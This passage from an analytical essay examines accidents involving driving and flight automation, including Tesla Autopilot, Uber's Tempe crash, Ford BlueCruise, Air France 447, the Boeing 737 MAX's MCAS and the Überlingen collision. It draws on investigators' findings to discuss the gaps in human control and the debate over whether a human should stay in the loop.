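The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable causes of the Williston crash. It attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were engaged. The other five replied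 with their plans, but Tesla had sent no official reply by the time of the Delray Beach report. In that report, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing cause, and faulted NHTSA for having no method of checking that manufacturers built in such limits.

Tesla argued that design limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This is a fair reading of SAE International's standard, but the standard only defines terms. It cannot justify leaving that decision to a driver who may not know that the car cannot detect crossing traffic. One board member, Christopher Hart, pointed out that very few owners read the manual, and that a driver who has read it may still consider this road a highway.

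NHTSA had reached a much milder conclusion about Williston. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports that the agency opened a defect investigation covering 43,781 cars in June 2016 and closed it the following January, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. The two agencies were answering different questions. A system can perform as designed and still leave a control gap if the design relies on drivers to notice something they tend to miss.

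### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary. The system was meant to drive the whole route by itself, which arguably made it a prototype of something well above Level 2 on SAE's scale, but Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, observes that she seems to have acted as though the car were at Level 3.

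The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The last column of the table is an assessment, based on the board's measurements, of whether an operator who first noticed Herzberg at each moment could still have avoided hitting her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Could a watchful operator have avoided the crash? |
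|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and the software classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Yes, but the car was finishing a bend, where drivers seldom look so far to the side |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still | As above |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Yes; by 3.9 the car was on the straight, 74 metres away, with her entering the next lane |
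| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Yes, though towards the end only with a quick reaction |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Only with a quick reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it | Very unlikely |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes | No, unless already reaching for the brake |
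| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | No |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after the car had hit Herzberg.

The software detected Herzberg early but never identified her as crossing the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each reclassification of Herzberg left it with no history of her movement. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and it allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians and could measure how they were moving.

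Uber designed the delay before braking to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard and plan another path, or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. If moderate braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber therefore relied entirely on the operator to prevent a collision in the worst emergencies, although the car did not alert her until it was too late.

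The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and respond. This looks like a cautious estimate. The board appears to have started from the time available and subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. But a car that brakes steadily covers only half as much ground while stopping as it would have covered at its original speed, so full braking could have begun about a second later and still stopped it short of her. (Real brakes take a moment to build up, which uses some of that second.)

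Visibility matters more to the board's conclusion. Four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing, standing with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so the test shows that the street lighting was adequate, but not when a driver at 44 mph would have noticed the pedestrian. Even so, an operator watching the road would very probably have seen her in time to at least slow the car.

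### The barriers that Uber removed

A standard Volvo of that model could warn its driver about pedestrians and brake for them automatically. Uber switched both functions off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

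Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo specified the pedestrian function. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on, so the technical conflict could be solved.

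Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for the recording, so that it could run more cars. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually did so after someone had reported a colleague. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones.

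On the control-gap account, Uber enlarged the residual control gap by removing barriers, then left one person to close it without checking whether she did. While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and had no consequences, though it happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier.

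The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing at that spot while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The operator and the company faced very different legal consequences. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The case has become a standard example of a moral crumple zone, but it is an imperfect one because Vasquez, unlike a driver with one second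 to react, could have watched the road. If there was an injustice, it was that nobody at Uber faced charges for decisions that made her inattention much more dangerous.

### Roles that drivers cannot fill

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, engineers, psychologists and philosophers at Delft examined the Williston and Tempe crashes and a third in California in 2018, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. They started with operational control, meaning who or what is physically moving the car. They found no gap at this level, because the software is always either driving or handing over to the driver, whether or not the driver is ready. A gap appears only when one considers whether the driver is able to take over.

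They then applied the two conditions for meaningful human control. They argued that all three cars failed the tracking condition because any relevant human reason called for braking or swerving, and the cars did neither. They assessed the tracing condition separately for drivers and designers. The drivers could understand that others might blame them, but research on monitoring suggested that they could not properly judge the system's abilities or their own. The designers knew what the system could not do, but used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for it. Since neither group met both parts of the tracing condition, nobody had meaningful control. The paper extends this conclusion to Level 1 to 3 automation in general.

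The researchers relied on preliminary reports and, for the third crash, on press coverage, so some of their account is now out of date. They attributed the Williston crash to an impaired sensor, but the NTSB found that Tesla had never designed the system to detect crossing traffic. If anything, this correction helps their case, because a design limit, unlike a faulty sensor, necessarily affects every car of that type.

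A more serious weakness is that they treat the drivers' failure to act as evidence that they lacked the capacity to act. At Tempe the operator had time and a clear view. The research on monitoring supports the claim that a person who could respond well at any given moment may be unable to stay ready for hours. These two problems call for different remedies. Drivers who have too little time need an earlier warning or a car that brakes by itself, but if they have time and stop watching, the enablers have to keep them engaged or stop relying on them.

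The Tempe crash does not prove even the second claim, because streaming a programme is a choice rather than a lapse. But the duty of moral control concerns the operators a company can expect to have. Uber had already caught 18 of its trained employees using phones, so it had little reason to expect that all the others would follow the rules.

The three crashes do not support including Level 1, because in all of them the car was steering itself, and a car with only adaptive cruise control does not do that. The paper acknowledges that human drivers might not have prevented the accidents even if they had been in control.

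### The Autopilot recall and the Benavides verdict

NHTSA eventually moved closer to the NTSB's position. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. A software update made alerts more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was attentive.

When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as inadequate data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA studied in more detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

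The Williston crash was therefore not an isolated case. In many of these crashes, too, inattention was a bigger problem than reaction time. On the same day, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had been adequate, because cars with the new software had continued to crash. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A jury has since divided responsibility for a crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami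 assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury held the manufacturer partly liable even though the driver was obviously at fault. This fits Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, in which an operator and an enabler can both be to blame for the same death. However, a single verdict is a poor guide to what other juries will do, and the percentages used to divide damages do not measure moral blame.

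In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of the system breaking traffic laws, such as by driving through red lights or into the wrong lane, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some drivers said the car had given no warning of what it was about to do. At Williston the hazard was a lorry, which a driver can see coming, but there is nothing to see beforehand when a car that has stopped properly at a red light suddenly sets off. As on the worn bend, the machine creates the hazard and its movement determines how much time the driver has left.

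### Hands-free cars and stationary ones

The most recent findings concern BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, which uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions eight days apart in early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. WardsAuto reports that neither car braked automatically, that three people died, and that the board considered overreliance on BlueCruise a factor in both crashes.

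In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. A witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda, then saw the crash in her mirror.

The crash in Philadelphia is harder to interpret. According to the NTSB, a car ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped vehicles, but its driver lost control and hit the barriers further on. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, which the board included in the probable cause. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the Ford was doing 72 mph where the limit was 45. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the Ford needed about 2.6 times the braking distance it would have needed at the limit. A sober driver at a legal speed might well have stopped in time, with or without BlueCruise.

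The design is still partly to blame. Ford lets drivers set the automatic speed control up to 20 mph above the limit, and the NTSB asked the company to change BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding and keep drivers more attentive. The board also called for federal performance standards, better detection of distraction and compulsory recording of crash data. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drunk. NHTSA was also investigating BlueCruise at the time (Carrier Management, 2026).

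Between the Williston and Philadelphia crashes, manufacturers went from sensing torque on the steering wheel to monitoring the driver's face with cameras, but the board still found that drivers relied too much on the automation. The cameras may nevertheless prevent some crashes, because investigators don't see the cases in which an alert made the driver look up in time.

### The crashes that did not happen

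Investigators choose their cases because something went badly wrong, so these cases don't show how often drivers supervise automation successfully. The driver was inattentive or impaired in almost every crash described here, but that is compatible with very different rates of success. Suppose that drivers are inattentive a third of the time, about as much as Vasquez looked down, and that every error they miss causes a crash. The other figures in the table are invented.

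| | Errors missed when attentive | Errors missed when inattentive | All errors caught | Crashes with an inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 1% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| Fleet B | 0.1% | 5% | 98% | 96% |

Drivers in fleet A miss ten times as many errors as drivers in fleet B. But an investigator who read only the crash files would find an inattentive driver in 96% of each fleet's crashes.

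After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with the automation on. This would give a valuable crash rate, but like other crash records, it would not show whether a low rate was due to good operators or good machines.

Crash files can record an operator's successful intervention as a failure. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the incident counts as a crash. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Nobody was hurt on most of those occasions, but no accident report describes how often the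 operator had stepped in to prevent an injury.

Uber collected some of the missing information. Whenever an operator took over, the tablet offered two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. Dividing the number of takeovers that prevented a crash by the total number of those takeovers and crashes would give a rough estimate of how often operators succeed. Operators would sometimes press the wrong button or none, and someone would have to replay each event in a simulator to find out whether the car would have coped by itself. However, a manufacturer that records takeovers could make this estimate before anyone dies in a crash.

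## Investigations of aircraft accidents

Airliners record what pilots say as well as what the aircraft does, so investigators can often reconstruct what a crew believed about the automation. Car crashes rarely leave that evidence. Airline pilots are also trained professionals with a colleague beside them, so their failures to make up for what the automation cannot do are particularly informative.

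### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes the sequence of events. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual stall protection.

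A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot at the controls instead raised it to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He partly complied, and about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the angle of attack was below 5 degrees.

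Then the stall warning sounded. The co-pilot selected full thrust and raised the nose again, and the aircraft stalled near 38,000 feet. The warning continued for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. The original fault had corrupted the speed displays for at most about a minute.

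### What the crew saw and what they had practised

The crew got an alarm and messages listing consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, but no message stated that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thought the bars might have led the co-pilot to believe that his inputs were right. No instrument displayed the angle of attack.

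The stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped when there was no valid reading. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore restart the warning, and raising the nose could stop it. At least twice, the co-pilot responded to the renewed warning by raising the nose.

Both co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming. They had practised losing the airspeed readings in a simulator, but knew the scenario beforehand. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. Their training material associated the shaking that precedes a stall with flying too fast, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. In Casner's simulator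 study, airline pilots had kept most of their handling skills, but the Air France co-pilot may never have acquired the skill he needed. Practice at ordinary manual flying might therefore not have been enough.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the airspeed probes could ice over. They were replacing the probes, and the first of the airline's aircraft had received new ones two days before the crash. Meanwhile, they relied on a written procedure for crews who lost their airspeed readings. Earlier crews had repeatedly failed to apply it, but none had strayed far from their flight path, so the risk seemed under control. Those flights show that many crews could get through the failure without the procedure.

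The BEA concluded that the safety model relied on crews first controlling the aircraft and then quickly diagnosing the fault to find the right procedure. The procedure does not help a crew that is too surprised to do either. The investigators recommended training in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

### How MCAS worked

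In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

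The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling at a high angle of attack. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high. The original version worked like this:

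1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the software read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading was too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.
3. It stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches, which move the same stabiliser.
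4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it could start again if the reading was still too high.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s this would have stopped an unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser.

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. According to a summary of the KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on this sensor alone and that pilots had not heard about the system. Euronews (2019) adds that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the automated flight controls malfunctioned.

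The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, did not know what MCAS was but saved the aircraft by eventually cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser, and continued to Jakarta. Their defect report was incomplete, the fault remained, and the next crew did not save the aircraft.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, but knowing its first step was of little use to the Ethiopian crew. They completed that step by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. The second step was to move it with the hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust, that the forces on the tail were too great. The crew restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

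### A correct response within seconds

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have moved by about 1.1 degrees in that time. After ten seconds it would have completed the full 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure because it expected the pilots to deal with it. This assumption affected how reliable the system had to be. Certification rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion.

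The earlier formula for the operator's catch rate shows how much such a classification can demand of a crew. Suppose a failure happens as often as the limit for major failures allows, but destroys the aircraft unless the pilots respond correctly. To keep such losses within the catastrophic limit, the pilots must succeed in a share of at least

1 − 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁵ = 0.9999

or 99.99% of cases. Even if nobody failed, researchers would have to test about 30,000 crews to be 95% confident of a success rate that high. The rules do not state the assumption in this form, and a particular failure may be much rarer than its limit. Still, calling a failure "major" because pilots will correct it can amount to a claim about human reliability that no practical experiment could confirm.

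An experiment could easily have cast doubt on the claim that pilots could close the control gap. Boeing had tested how pilots coped when the stabiliser moved by itself, but not under realistic conditions, because the tests left out the false stall warning and other alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also produce. The company already had a reason to doubt the claim. Congressional investigators later reported that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots could not have checked the claim themselves beforehand, because their manuals did not describe MCAS.

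The BEA had pointed out the same weakness six years before the Lion Air crash. The loss of airspeed readings was also classified as a "major" failure, and the investigators found that the Air France pilots had not behaved as assumed in that classification.

American rules require cockpit equipment to let the crew intervene appropriately, and safety analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. But *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper presented in 2025 by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that the industry still has no well-established common method for validating those descriptions. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked two SAE committees to address the problem, and a joint group has begun drafting guidance.

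Boeing's changes mostly reduced what the pilots had to do. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS activates only when both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always override it with the control column. American regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and also required simulator training. On the control-gap account, comparing the sensors is safety engineering, while the limits on MCAS and the training also improve the pilots' control. The crashes had other causes too, and Creedy's summary of the Indonesian report includes poor maintenance and pilot errors.

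### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that first alerts crews to traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues coordinated "resolution advisories" for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

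The German investigators reconstructed the last minute from the recorders in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain complies |
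| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out the system's advisory to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot asked "Descend?" and mentioned the advisory again later, but nobody reconsidered the decision to descend. The controller then said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.

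Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision by itself. The BFU found that the instruction, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not also sent the Boeing down. If the Tupolev crew had followed their TCAS advisory, the aircraft would presumably have moved apart. Adding a second safeguard created a new way to fail because the crew had no settled rule for which to follow when the two conflicted.

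The controller also had a control gap. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a night-time practice his employer had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, the backup had failed, and nobody had told him that the visual conflict warning on his radar was unavailable. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

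In 2004 a man whose wife and children had died in the crash killed the controller in revenge. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, most of them managers, of negligent homicide. In this case the court did hold some of the enablers responsible.

### Whom the pilots must obey

The rules and manuals in force that night could support either following a TCAS advisory or obeying a conflicting instruction from air traffic control. A technical annex of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to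 an advisory.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing a bulletin that covered this danger when the aircraft collided. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described an earlier case in which a controller had given an instruction opposite to an advisory, and it urged all crews to follow advisories.

In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what the controller said before, during or after the advisory, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its operating procedures accordingly in November 2003. A pilot must now follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the pilot has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Code7700's *Case Study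 DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that American crews had always been taught to put TCAS first.

The rule exists because pilots normally have no better information than the machine. At night, with the two aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second, the crews could not reliably avoid each other by sight, and the controller's radar picture was several seconds old. Overriding the machine would have given the crew more discretion without making them better able to avoid the collision. People still exercise control under such a rule, mostly beforehand, by deciding which instruction should prevail and training crews to follow it.

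Even when the rule is clear, crews may not follow a TCAS advisory. In a case Swiss investigators reported in 2013, a crew first followed an advisory but then returned to the controller's instructions, and two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Engineers have also changed TCAS to better handle cases in which a crew does not follow its advisory. At Überlingen, TCAS could not reverse its advisories because the aircraft were too close in height. A later version can do so when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending towards a collision.

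### What pilots have that drivers lack

Airlines and regulators provide much more support for an operator than carmakers do.

| | Airline crew | Driver of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Professional licence and regular medical checks | Ordinary driving licence |
| Training | Instruction on the aircraft type, with repeated simulator checks | Often none on the particular system |
| Second person | A trained colleague who monitors | Usually nobody, or an untrained passenger |
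| Time to respond | Often minutes, but sometimes seconds | Often a few seconds |
| Certification | Regulator approves the aircraft type and examines failures | Varies, and in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars |

Each advantage had limits in these accidents. The more experienced Air France co-pilot had over 6,500 flying hours, and both co-pilots had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings only months earlier. The more experienced co-pilot correctly asked his colleague to descend, but their cooperation then broke down. In the Tupolev, the person who questioned the decision had too little authority to change it. The time to act was also shorter than the remaining flight time, because the Air France aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

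If selected and trained crews can misread an unexplained handover, car manufacturers should not assume that ordinary drivers will do better. But some of the pilots' problems have no equivalent on the road. A driver whose speedometer fails can still see how fast the car is going and can usually stop, while a pilot at 35,000 feet has to keep flying with whatever information remains.

The accidents do not show that pilots are a poor safeguard overall. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure to follow. Because the research covers only successes, it cannot show how often pilots succeed overall. But it does show that removing pilots would remove a source of solutions that designers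 had not thought of.

These rescues, though, depended on people who had spent years learning how their aircraft worked and who usually had a colleague to fly while they thought about the problem. The rescues are therefore not evidence that a driver can do the same.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this an extended minimum-crew operation and required it to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. In June 2025 the agency concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports.

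The conclusion rests on work by the Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a large survey, earlier literature and two simulator experiments. The resting pilot would be away for two to two and a half hours at a time. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, whereas the outcome of Air France 447 was decided within one minute.

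Their own experiment found no effect of this grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but few pilots took part, so it could easily have missed one. Crews did report difficulty working together again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of the loop for so long. In an emergency, when workload is highest, the pilot flying would have to brief a colleague while handling the fault.

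In the Überlingen collision, the Boeing's captain was flying alone when the traffic alert sounded because the co-pilot had just gone to the lavatory. The captain followed the advisory correctly, but the crew took 23 seconds to report it to the controller. The BFU attributed the delay to the captain's workload and a busy radio frequency.

Other risks include the incapacitation of the only pilot at the controls, fatigue, and the loss of cross-checking, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits will need automatic safety backups and systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats before EASA reconsiders single-pilot operations.

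IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further. It told ICAO that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that anyone could ever manage the new risks. The European research does not support such a general conclusion. Rutten and colleagues could not assess some of the proposed cockpit systems because the manufacturers had not supplied the details, so better evidence could still change the result.

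The agency was nevertheless right to make the proposal wait until its supporters can show that pilots would cope. Regulators had accepted that as an assumption with MCAS. In September 2025, AFM said the decision had effectively halted work on rules for smaller cockpit crews.

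## Whether a human should stay in the loop

The European aviation regulator would not accept one pilot at the controls without evidence that this was as safe as two. Critics of human oversight also want any company or government that relies on an operator to show first that the operator can do the job. Both demands fit the control-gap account, in which giving an operator meaningful control is only one of four ways to close a gap.

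### A duty to intervene

People who want to keep a human in the loop usually appeal to safety, as the pilots' federation IFALPA does, or to responsibility, as Sparrow did when he objected to autonomous weapons. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) examine both reasons in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that the law may require users of autonomous cars to watch the road and intervene, but only as long as this leads to fewer accidents than letting the cars drive themselves. For instance, if autonomous cars cut accidents by 15% and watchful users cut deaths by another 15%, users should watch. They would lose some benefits, since nobody could nap in the car or ride home drunk, and many disabled people could not use one.

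Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that the user's duty to intervene would stay useful for long. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. A car that drives better than that might need intervention once every 2 million kilometres, or once every 133 years at 15,000 kilometres a year. Users can also cause accidents by overriding a car that was driving correctly.

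A little algebra shows when the duty stops helping. Suppose the car makes e dangerous errors per million kilometres, the user catches a share c of them, and needless interventions cause w crashes over the same distance. If every uncaught error causes a crash, the user prevents more crashes than they cause only while

e > w/c

A user who catches half of the car's errors but causes 0.2 crashes per million kilometres improves safety only while the car makes more than 0.4 errors per million kilometres. If the user catches only a quarter of the errors, that threshold rises to 0.8.

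This test is too easy to pass in a Level 2 car, which would drive so badly alone that almost any driver would improve on it. A driver who cuts the errors from ten to four would pass, even though four is eight times the 0.5 errors treated as acceptable in the earlier invented example. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, by contrast, have in mind a car that already drives at least as safely as the average person, so letting it run alone is a real option.

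Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about blame applies to both kinds of car. When a state convicts someone of causing a death through inattention, it tells the public that this person should have prevented the death. They call that accusation a form of defamation if the person never had a real chance to prevent it. A duty that saves lives overall could still lead to such accusations in individual cases, so they limit the duty to dangers that the driver could reasonably have foreseen and reacted to in time.

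One proposal would separate paying for accidents from assigning blame. Everyone who uses an autonomous car imposes a similar small risk on others, so all users could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to distance driven. This would compensate victims without treating the users who happen to have accidents as more blameworthy than the rest. By itself, though, it would give manufacturers little reason to make safer cars, so insurers would also need a way to recover money from a manufacturer at fault.

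### Human drivers as "drunk robots"

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, think that the human should eventually leave the driving seat altogether. Their argument has four steps:

1. As long as driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, it is unethical to sell them.
2. People may risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not consented.
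3. Once driverless cars pose less risk to others than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary risk, much as a drunk driver does.
4. Driving should then be illegal.

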